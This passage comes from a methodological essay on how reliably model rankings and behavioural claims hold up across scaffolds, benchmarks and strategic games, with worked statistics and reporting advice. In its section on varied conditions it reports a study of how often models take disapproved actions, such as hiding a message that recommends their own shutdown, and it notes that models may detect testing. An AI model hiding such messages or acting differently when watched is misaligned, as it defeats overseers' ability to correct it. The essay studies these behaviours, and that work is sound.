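Hardy and colleagues also calculated inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similar the model rankings would be under two randomly chosen scaffolds, given the same tasks. It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard, so the two benchmarks appear to differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

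Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures appear to describe rankings made with a single scaffold, because they almost equal the inter-scaffold reliabilities. If so, averaging over more scaffolds would raise reliability considerably, but Online-Mind2Web would need about two dozen to reach a reliability of 0.8.

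Some of the estimates are based on very little data. The results for USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems, include 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Only one model therefore ran in both scaffolds, which isn't enough to estimate how much the effect of a scaffold varies between models. The reported reliability of 0.375 must depend heavily on the analysis's starting assumptions. Online-Mind2Web has better coverage, since ten of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds.

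Reliability can also be low because of the models rather than the benchmark. If the models are nearly equal in ability, *M* is small and they are hard to rank even with a careful test. The same benchmark would rank a more varied group more reliably, so Hardy and colleagues describe their results as applying to the current set of leading models.

Spreading tasks over different benchmarks raised reliability much more than adding tasks to one of them. With the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144.

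Hardy and colleagues checked two rankings of the models against results on four other benchmarks. One ranking used plain average scores, and the other used estimates adjusted for scaffolds, tasks and benchmarks. Agreement averaged 0.46 for the plain scores and 0.79 for the adjusted estimates, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The adjusted ranking agreed more closely with all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and chance could explain the difference on any single benchmark.

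Absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. Hardy and colleagues conclude that none of the nine can provide reliable absolute scores for models. A study of cooperation could therefore rank models fairly well but give no basis for claiming that any of them cooperates, say, 70% of the time.

### A worked example with aggressive takeovers

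Few published results from strategic play are complete enough for this kind of analysis, but Zúñiga Bolívar ran four models with the same three prompt styles. The table reproduces the percentages of aggressive takeovers in the game without noise and adds the averages.

| Model | Default | Prose | Self-Refine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 | 48.3 |
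| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 | 32.0 |
| Average | 23.5 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 41.8 |

Each figure is the sum of the overall average, a deviation for the model, a deviation for the style, and a remainder. Claude's average is 7.5 points below the overall average of 41.8, and Self-Refine's is 9.4 points above it. If Claude responded to Self-Refine like the other models, its figure would be 41.8 − 7.5 + 9.4, or about 44. The actual figure is 59, so the remainder is 15 points.

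A two-way analysis of variance squares these deviations, adds them up and divides by the number of independent comparisons:

- Models: 937.7 / 3 = 312.6
- Styles: 2,017.2 / 2 = 1,008.6
- Remainders: 754.8 / 6 = 125.8

The models' averages would differ somewhat even if all four models had the same true average, because the three remainders for each model don't cancel exactly. The analysis therefore subtracts the remainder figure and estimates the true variance between models as (312.6 − 125.8)/3, or about 62. The estimate for styles is (1,008.6 − 125.8)/4, or about 221. The remaining variance, about 126, combines the interaction with error. All three variances are in squared percentage points.

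The reliability of a ranking based on one style is 62/(62 + 126), or 0.33. With three styles, it is 62/(62 + 126/3), or 0.60. Eight styles would give just under 0.80 and nine would give 0.82, so a researcher who wanted at least 0.8 would need nine.

More simulated runs would hardly change this. With 500 runs per figure, luck in the selection process accounts for only about 4 of the 126. An infinite number of runs would raise the single-style reliability from 0.33 to 0.34.

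For an absolute claim about how often a model's aggressive strategies take over, the 221 also counts as error. Reliability is then 0.15 with one style and 0.35 with three, and reaching 0.8 would require 23 styles.

With only four models, these estimates are very uncertain. *Ask Which, Not How Good* notes the same weakness in its own field, where tens of thousands of answers can give a precise estimate of the error, but the estimate of the variance between systems still depends on the number of systems minus one. Here, a standard 95% interval for the three-style reliability runs from 0 to about 0.97. Leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro reduces the single-style reliability from 0.33 to 0.08, while leaving out Claude raises it to 0.61. The figure of about nine styles therefore illustrates the method and shouldn't be used as a rule. Gringras's reliability estimate for safety scores, from six models, also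 has a very wide interval.

The three styles are also a poor sample of scaffolds, because prose is more a framing of the game than a scaffold. Without prose, only two styles are left, and the single-style reliability is 0.16.

A researcher comparing just two models doesn't need the coefficient and can instead calculate the gap under each scaffold and see how much it varies. Gemini 2.5 Flash's takeover rate was 12 points higher than Claude's with Default and 33 points higher with Prose, but 3 points lower with Self-Refine. The average gap is 14 points, with a standard error of about 10. Because there are only three gaps, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly −31 to 59 points. With 500 runs per figure, the gap under Default alone is five times its standard error, so a researcher who had used only Default would have been confident of a difference that the three scaffolds together do not establish.

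### Inferring tendencies from varied conditions

Researchers can vary many conditions independently and estimate the effect of each, instead of building a few complete scaffolds. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Propensity Inference*. They studied how often models take actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They varied 12 factors at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments.

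Half of the factors were strategic, meaning they changed the reasons for acting, for example by creating a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people in the scenario. The others, several of which are features of a scaffold, included instructions about how independently to act, the amount of irrelevant material in the environment, and the name of the tag the model was told to put around its reasoning.

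The analysis works with odds. If the probability of an action is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the statistical model is

log odds = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂

where *b* is a starting level for each combination of model and environment, and each *c* is the effect of one factor at its current setting. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as do rises from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98%. This is useful for cooperation rates, which are often close to 0% or 100%. A change from 96% to 98% looks trivial in percentage points, but it halves the number of defections.

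AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* summarises a study in which strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and cautions that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. Any figure for how much of a model's play is due to the scaffold could likewise change with the scaffolds tested. A study that compares memory windows of two and three rounds will probably attribute less variation to memory than one that compares windows of two and eighty.

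Irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. Järviniemi and colleagues assume a single effect for each factor when they pool several models, which would hide these differences. They also fitted a separate equation to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment, which is a good way to check that assumption. Where goal instructions or goal conflict had a clear effect, it went in the expected direction 92% of the time.

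Järviniemi and colleagues have more confidence in the effects on individual models than in comparisons between models, which also differ in ability, how often they misbehave and whether they notice that they are being tested. The evidence also comes from only 11 environments, some of which are variations on the same scenario, and they describe the difficulty of building essentially different ones as a major bottleneck on the strength of their evidence. The 628,653 samples can't make up for this, just as 250,000 recipients can't make up for ten names. Since the pooled equations also assume that each effect is the same in every environment, their error bars are probably too narrow for predictions about a new one.

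Järviniemi and colleagues also had to avoid what they call circular analysis. Unsanctioned behaviour typically never occurred in their first environments, so they revised the environments until it did. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scaffold with a reflection step until a model defects, then removes the reflection step and sees cooperation recover. Cooperation would probably recover somewhat even if reflection had no effect, because the researcher stopped adjusting when the score was unusually low. To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly chosen settings and models. Studies of cooperation can do the same, and should collect fresh data once the scaffolds are final.

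### Choosing the scaffolds

Researchers first need to define the universe of scaffolds precisely. It might include every scaffold that shows the model between 2 and 80 past rounds, makes one to three calls per move and leaves the choice of move to the model. A vague definition makes it hard to judge whether the sample is fair. For example, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three kinds of prompt as a sample from a universe of commonly used strategies. Readers who want to apply its coefficients to a fourth kind have to decide for themselves whether that kind belongs to the universe.

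If the claim concerns models as people use them, the best sample is of deployed scaffolds, weighted by usage. Such a sample directly supports a claim about the average, but it is hard to assemble because companies rarely publish their scaffolds or usage figures. Public code is easier to obtain but may not be typical, and many public scaffolds share components. Ten scaffolds that use the same memory code provide much less information about memory than ten independent ones. The 25 entries from the Concordia contest are a convenient source, but their designers all worked towards the same score.

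A factorial sample, in which researchers choose a few components and build every combination, suits a profile claim or a search for causes. For example, combining a short or long memory window with an optional reflection step and an optional payoff calculator makes eight scaffolds. Each setting appears in four scaffolds, so every match contributes to the estimate of every component's effect. However, the eight scaffolds contain only two memory windows. Putting *s* = 8 into the formula treats the scaffolds as independent draws, which will exaggerate the reliability if most of the interaction comes from memory.

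Researchers can challenge a claim that a model cooperates under every scaffold by repeatedly changing the scaffold to reduce cooperation and reporting the lowest rate they find. This can refute the claim, but it can't estimate the average rate, because the search favours extreme scaffolds. The lowest rate is also partly due to chance. If a model's true rate is 80% in each of 20 scaffolds and the standard error is 5 points, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 71% on average. The researchers should therefore rerun the worst scaffold with new matches and report only the new rate.

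### Crossing, counting and budgeting

Every model should play every game against every opponent in every scaffold. If some scaffolds are used only with some games, researchers can't tell whether the scaffold or the game caused a difference. When running every combination is too expensive, they can assign combinations at random, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, as long as the models still have many scaffolds in common.

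The number of matches matters more than the number of rounds. One early defection can set off retaliation for the rest of a match, so the rounds are not independent. Suppose researchers record 20 matches of 50 rounds, and the correlation between any two rounds of the same match is 0.5. The 1,000 decisions then contain about as much information as 39 independent ones. For a cooperation rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent decisions. The simplest solution is to calculate one cooperation rate per match and treat it as a single observation. This gives one observation per pair in self-play and one per group in an experiment such as Zhu and colleagues' gossip game.

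Each combination of model, scaffold and game also needs more than one match. With a single match, researchers can't tell whether a model's unusual behavior is luck or a real tendency in that scaffold and game. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per combination for this reason.

A reasonable design might have eight scaffolds, four games, three opponents and 20 matches per combination, for a total of 1,920 matches per model. If each match lasts 20 rounds, the model makes 38,400 decisions. Scripted opponents need no model calls, so at one call per decision the model also makes 38,400 calls. If half the scaffolds add one reflection call per round, the total rises to 57,600. Ten models would need 19,200 matches.

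Whether this is the best use of the budget depends on the variances. Suppose the model-by-scaffold variance is 126, as in the takeover data, and cooperation rates vary between matches with a standard deviation of 30 points. For a claim limited to these four games and three opponents, the error in a model's average, after removing the scaffold main effects, is

√(126/8 + 900/1,920) ≈ 4.0 points

Almost all of this error comes from having only eight scaffolds. Doubling the matches to 40 per combination would double the cost and still leave the error at about 4.0 points. Using 16 scaffolds with 10 matches per combination would reduce the error to 2.9 points at about the current cost of playing the matches, but it would require building eight more scaffolds.

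Researchers rarely know these variances in advance. Generalizability theory therefore separates a G study, which estimates them, from a D study, which uses the estimates to compare possible designs. A pilot with many scaffolds and only two or three matches per combination could serve as the G study. It should include as many models as the budget allows, since the variance between models is the hardest to estimate from only a few models.

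## Reporting a result and judging a published claim

To repeat an experiment, another team needs the details of the player as well as the model's name and the cooperation rate. Each missing detail can mislead readers differently.

### What another team needs to rebuild the player

- Model version and reasoning setting. OpenAI retired GPT-4o mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun had tested it. A team that repeats the experiment with a similarly named model may mistake a change of weights for a failure to replicate. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, belongs here too, because a high temperature can make a model look indecisive.
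- The prompts as the scaffold sent them, not just their templates. In Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, the answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that splits up the question, but in at most five of the inputs at any one worker position. A reader who saw only the original questions would assume that every call included the options.
- Memory content and length. Two teams could both report that the model saw "the full history" and still get very different play, as GPT-4o's choices in the traffic game showed. The report should state whether the history was raw or summarised and whether it included the model's earlier reasoning.
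- The number and purpose of extra calls. If a report leaves out a call that asked the model to criticise its draft, readers will take a revised answer for a spontaneous one.
- Tools and their outputs. A payoff calculator might return a table of scores, or it might return the sentence "defecting would have earned 8 more points". Without the outputs, readers can't tell whether the model worked out that defection pays or the software told it.
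- The parser and the share of invalid moves for each model. Parser defaults made up 12.6% of the prisoner's dilemma moves that Pechon-Elkins and Chun recorded. That may sound tolerable, but almost all of them came from one model.
- Opponents and their scaffolds. The first release of the same study reported that models that were good at bluffing were bad at judging a partner's confidence. Among four models whose own replies were sound, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.98. It shrank to −0.36 once the researchers recalculated the ratings from valid games, and with four models that can't be distinguished from zero. The four models' ratings had absorbed the faults of their opponents.
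- Seeds and the number of matches. When Liu and colleagues ran their retrained Mistral in the traveler's dilemma, between 12% and 25% of runs collapsed into defection at some window lengths, while the rest mostly cooperated. If one run in eight collapses, a study with three seeds has a two-thirds chance of seeing no collapse at all.
- The stopping rule, both for a match and for data collection. A team that keeps adding matches until a difference becomes significant will find too many differences.

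The stopping rule for a match can also change how to interpret the other details. Liu and colleagues write that each match continued with a probability of 99% after every round, up to a maximum of 500, but elsewhere they describe matches of 500 rounds. If the endings were random, the average match lasted about 99 rounds, and more than half ended before an 80-round memory window could fill. If every match ran for 500 rounds, the window was full most of the time. Their note on the condition without memory refers to "the 500 rounds", which suggests that every match ran the full length, but a team trying to rebuild the experiment would have to ask them to be sure.

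### Presenting the numbers

Suppose a team compares two fictitious models, Alder and Birch, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The team draws eight scaffolds at random from a list of 200 that it published in advance. All 200 show the model between 2 and 80 past rounds, make one to three calls per move and let the model choose the move. Each model plays 120 matches in each scaffold, 40 against each of three scripted opponents. The table gives the cooperation rates.

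| Rounds shown | Calls per move | Alder | Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 71% | +17 |
| 5 | 2 | 84% | 66% | +18 |
| 8 | 3 | 79% | 74% | +5 |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 69% | +21 |
| 20 | 2 | 81% | 63% | +18 |
| 30 | 2 | 83% | 71% | +12 |
| 60 | 1 | 62% | 70% | −8 |
| 75 | 3 | 57% | 68% | −11 |
| Average | | 78% | 69% | +9 |

A report should print the whole table, because the averages don't show that Birch cooperates more than Alder in two of the eight scaffolds. It should also state this reversal and give the range for each model (57% to 90% for Alder, 63% to 74% for Birch).

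The average gap is 9 points, with a standard error of 4.4 calculated from the variation between the eight gaps (95% interval about −1 to 19). The gap varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of about 12 points (95% interval 8 to 25). If cooperation rates vary between matches by 30 points, luck within matches alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 4. Most of the variation is therefore model-by-scaffold interaction.

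The lowest result can matter more than the average if someone has to rely on the model. In their repaired benchmark of trade records, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score but scored 0 on its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. That benchmark measures ability, but a negotiating agent that usually cooperates and occasionally defects for a whole match would present the same problem.

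### One result in three wordings

A team that had run only the scaffold with ten rounds and one call would have found a gap of 21 points, more than five times its standard error. It might have written:

> Alder is an inherently cooperative model, and it is more cooperative than Birch.

This is an overclaim. The comparison is statistically secure for one scaffold, but the sentence mentions no scaffold, game or opponent, and "inherently" implies that none of them matters. The same data fully support a claim about the two systems:

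> In a scaffold that shows the last ten rounds and makes one call per move, Alder cooperated in 90% of its decisions and Birch in 69% when playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against three scripted opponents.

With all eight scaffolds, the team can make a claim about the model, averaged over the universe it defined:

> Alder cooperates in an estimated 78% of its decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against these opponents (95% interval 68% to 88%). This estimate applies to scaffolds that show 2 to 80 past rounds, make one to three calls per move and let the model choose the move. Alder's rate ranged from 57% to 90% across the eight scaffolds tested. The study does not establish whether Alder cooperates more than Birch on average.

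The supported version is longer and less exciting than the overclaim, and an abstract may not have room for all of it. If it doesn't, moving the interval to the main text is safer than moving the description of the scaffolds, because without that description readers will make their own assumptions about which scaffolds the result covers.

For a claim about every scaffold, the team could write that Alder "cooperated in more than half of its decisions in all eight scaffolds tested", but not that it "always" does so, because 192 scaffolds on the list remain untested. The table also suggests a profile where Alder cooperates less once it sees 60 rounds or more, but the team should call this a hypothesis until they have tested it on new scaffolds.

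### Registering the scaffolds and running every defensible analysis

A team that can choose its scaffold after seeing the table could report a 21-point lead for Alder or an 11-point lead for Birch, with correct numbers in either case. Pre-registration, publishing a dated plan before collecting data, prevents this. The plan should state the scaffolds or the rule for drawing them, the number of matches, and the main comparison.

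Researchers can change a registered plan if they disclose the change. Gringras registered a set of questions that he believed tested sycophancy, then realised that they tested factual recall. He registered a suitable benchmark in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. Readers can judge that decision because they can see both versions of the plan.

A team that registers its scaffolds still has many choices to make about the analysis. If it is studying cooperation, it might count empty replies as defections, leave them out, or rerun the matches in which they occurred. It might include or exclude the opening round, and might weight the three opponents equally or by how common each type of partner is. These options alone give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. If the team publishes only one, readers can't tell whether the other eleven would lead to the same conclusion.

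A specification curve shows the results of all the alternative analyses together. Gringras's plan lists 29 choices that a researcher could make in different ways. His main curve varies three of them (the benchmarks, the models and the handling of unreadable answers), giving 18 analyses. A broader exploratory curve varies nine, giving 384. Identifying refusals by keywords instead of using a language model as judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

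A specification curve should include only analyses that someone could reasonably defend. Adding twenty analyses that treat a model's empty replies as decisions to defect would not make a claim about the model more robust.

Neither safeguard can make up for a bad measure. Zhang and colleagues pre-registered a stress test and confirmed their prediction with the scorer they had named in advance. When they scored the same runs against the true records, the effect disappeared. Registration had prevented them from picking a convenient scorer after seeing the results, but it could not show that the scorer measured what they cared about.

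### What existing guides require

None of the 2025 and 2026 guides discussed here is designed for strategic play, but several cover parts of the list. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a voluntary draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article, the draft stresses documenting settings such as reasoning effort and temperature, and evaluation protocols set token budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent. These correspond to the reasoning setting and part of the stopping rule. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate domain of evaluation.

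NIST AI 800-3 applies generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate several sources of variation at once, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It reports that these mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A mixed model could also provide the uncertainty interval for a model-by-scaffold interaction.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide asks evaluators to define what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. It defines an evaluation protocol as including the test items, the format of prompts, the way evaluators query the model and the scoring of outputs. This definition covers the prompts, some model settings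 and part of the parser. The guide also asks evaluators who adjust a protocol as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would be a good rule for anyone tuning a scaffold.

However, the guide excludes agentic evaluations and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. A study of whether a scaffolded model cooperates is usually both. For agents, the guide refers evaluators to NIST's draft, METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, among others.

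The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the source of most of the reliability figures for agent benchmarks, identifies results by model, reasoning effort and scaffold. Readers can therefore see when two scores come from different systems, but they cannot learn what a scaffold contains from its name.

The validity card that Zhang and colleagues propose for each benchmark comes closest to what a study of play needs. It is part of an audit that covers which decisions the scaffold makes, what the scorer rewards and how results vary between seeds, including the worst case. This gives readers much of what they need to know about tools, parsers and seeds. The researchers compared seven sets of agent benchmarks and found none that both reported the worst case over seeds and treated the scaffold's share of the work as a variable.

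These guides mainly cover tests of ability, which usually have no opponent that adapts to the player. Researchers who follow them will still need to report the opponents' scaffolds, the exact contents of the memory window, and the rule for ending a match.

### When one common scaffold is enough

Wider testing costs less for games than for many agent benchmarks. Pechon-Elkins and Chun report that 1,855 games took about 60 hours and roughly $80 in API fees, or about four cents a game. At that price, 19,200 matches with ten models would cost around $830. The real figure could be many times higher, because that study mostly used small, cheap models and cut replies off at 1,024 tokens, which turned out to be too few. The staff time to build and check eight scaffolds will probably cost more than the API fees.

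One common scaffold is enough for some decisions. A company that wants to replace the model inside an existing product needs to know how the candidates play in that product's scaffold. A developer may want to check whether a new version of its weights plays differently from the last one under a fixed test. A common scaffold gives all the models the same instructions, memory and parser, so differences in play come from the models, from how well each fits the scaffold, or from chance.

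The usual objection to giving every model the same prompt is that the prompt may suit some models better than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, but says that the case for identical prompts depends on the goal. The objection is a good reason to tune prompts in tests of ability, because evaluators learn little about the most a model can do from a prompt that works badly for it. It is a much weaker reason to tune them in tests of dispositions, since there is no "best" cooperation rate to bring out. If a team adjusted each model's prompt until the model cooperated as much as possible, the results would mostly reflect how persistently the team had tuned the prompts.

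A scaffold shared by all models still has to work for each of them. Pechon-Elkins and Chun gave all seven models the same limit on reply length, but it was too low for some. Before comparing scores, researchers should raise such limits until nearly all replies from every model are valid.

The result also remains a comparison of models combined with scaffolds. In an audit of τ-bench, a benchmark of tool use, Zhang and colleagues found that switching among its four built-in scaffolds moved the same model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. A team with a small budget can run all its models on one common scaffold and also run the models it wants to generalize about on a second. The second should differ in a feature likely to affect the result, such as a much longer memory window. Two scaffolds are too few to estimate an average across scaffolds, but they can reveal a reversal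 in the results.

### A worked judgement: "intrinsic" cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues discuss combinations of model and game in which cooperation stayed high as the memory window grew. They write that this appears to arise mainly from "an intrinsic tendency toward cooperation in certain models" and an understanding of the long-term benefits of cooperating. "Appears" is a reasonable hedge, but "intrinsic" places the tendency in the weights and suggests that it would survive a change of scaffold.

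The remark covers Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in several games, and four other models only in the prisoner's dilemma. A tendency that appears in one game out of four is hard to call a general property of a model. The paper elsewhere describes one of those four models, Mistral-7B, as suffering from the memory curse in all four games. The case for a general property is strongest for Llama, because with any memory it cooperated almost without exception in three games, and its cooperation collapsed only in the trust game.

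The best evidence for a built-in tendency comes from a condition that the paper hardly discusses. With no memory and no written reasoning, Llama earned exactly the payoff for full cooperation in the same three games, even though it had no record of a cooperative partner to respond to and couldn't write out the long-term benefits. The cooperative action was labeled A₀ in the public goods game and A₃ in the traveler's dilemma, so a preference for one label can't explain both results. In the trust game, though, Llama earned exactly the payoff for mutual defection. And when the prompt asked for reasoning first, it contributed almost nothing in the public goods game without memory. Llama therefore seems to have a cooperative default in three games, but a request to reason can override it.

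The data do not separate this default from the other factor, because the instruction to aim for long-term total payoff already gave every player a reason to cooperate. With a long memory (80 rounds visible), the models' reasoning contained relatively more forward-looking words where cooperation survived (a ratio of 0.504) than elsewhere (0.340). This fits an explanation based on understanding and does not require an intrinsic tendency to cooperate.

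Liu and colleagues varied the length and content of the memory and whether the model wrote out its reasoning, which is more than most studies vary. They kept the goal instruction fixed and the temperature at 0.7, and their scaffolds had no separate reflection step or tools. Each model played only against copies of itself, so Llama's record in the prisoner's dilemma is little evidence of how it would treat a partner who exploits it.

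A wording that fits these results would be:

Llama-3.3-70B played four games against itself with memory windows of 1 to 80 rounds, under instructions to maximise long-term payoff and to reason before each move. It almost always cooperated in three of the games. In the fourth, the trust game, its cooperation fell from 100% with one round visible to 7% with eighty.

This describes a profile over the memory windows tested. To justify a broader claim about Llama, researchers would have to remove the goal instruction, add a reflection step and replace the copies with scripted opponents, at least one of which defects. If Llama still cooperated with the cooperative scripts in the same three games, they could fairly report "a tendency to cooperate in these games across the scaffolds tested", but they would still have no measurement to support calling it "intrinsic".
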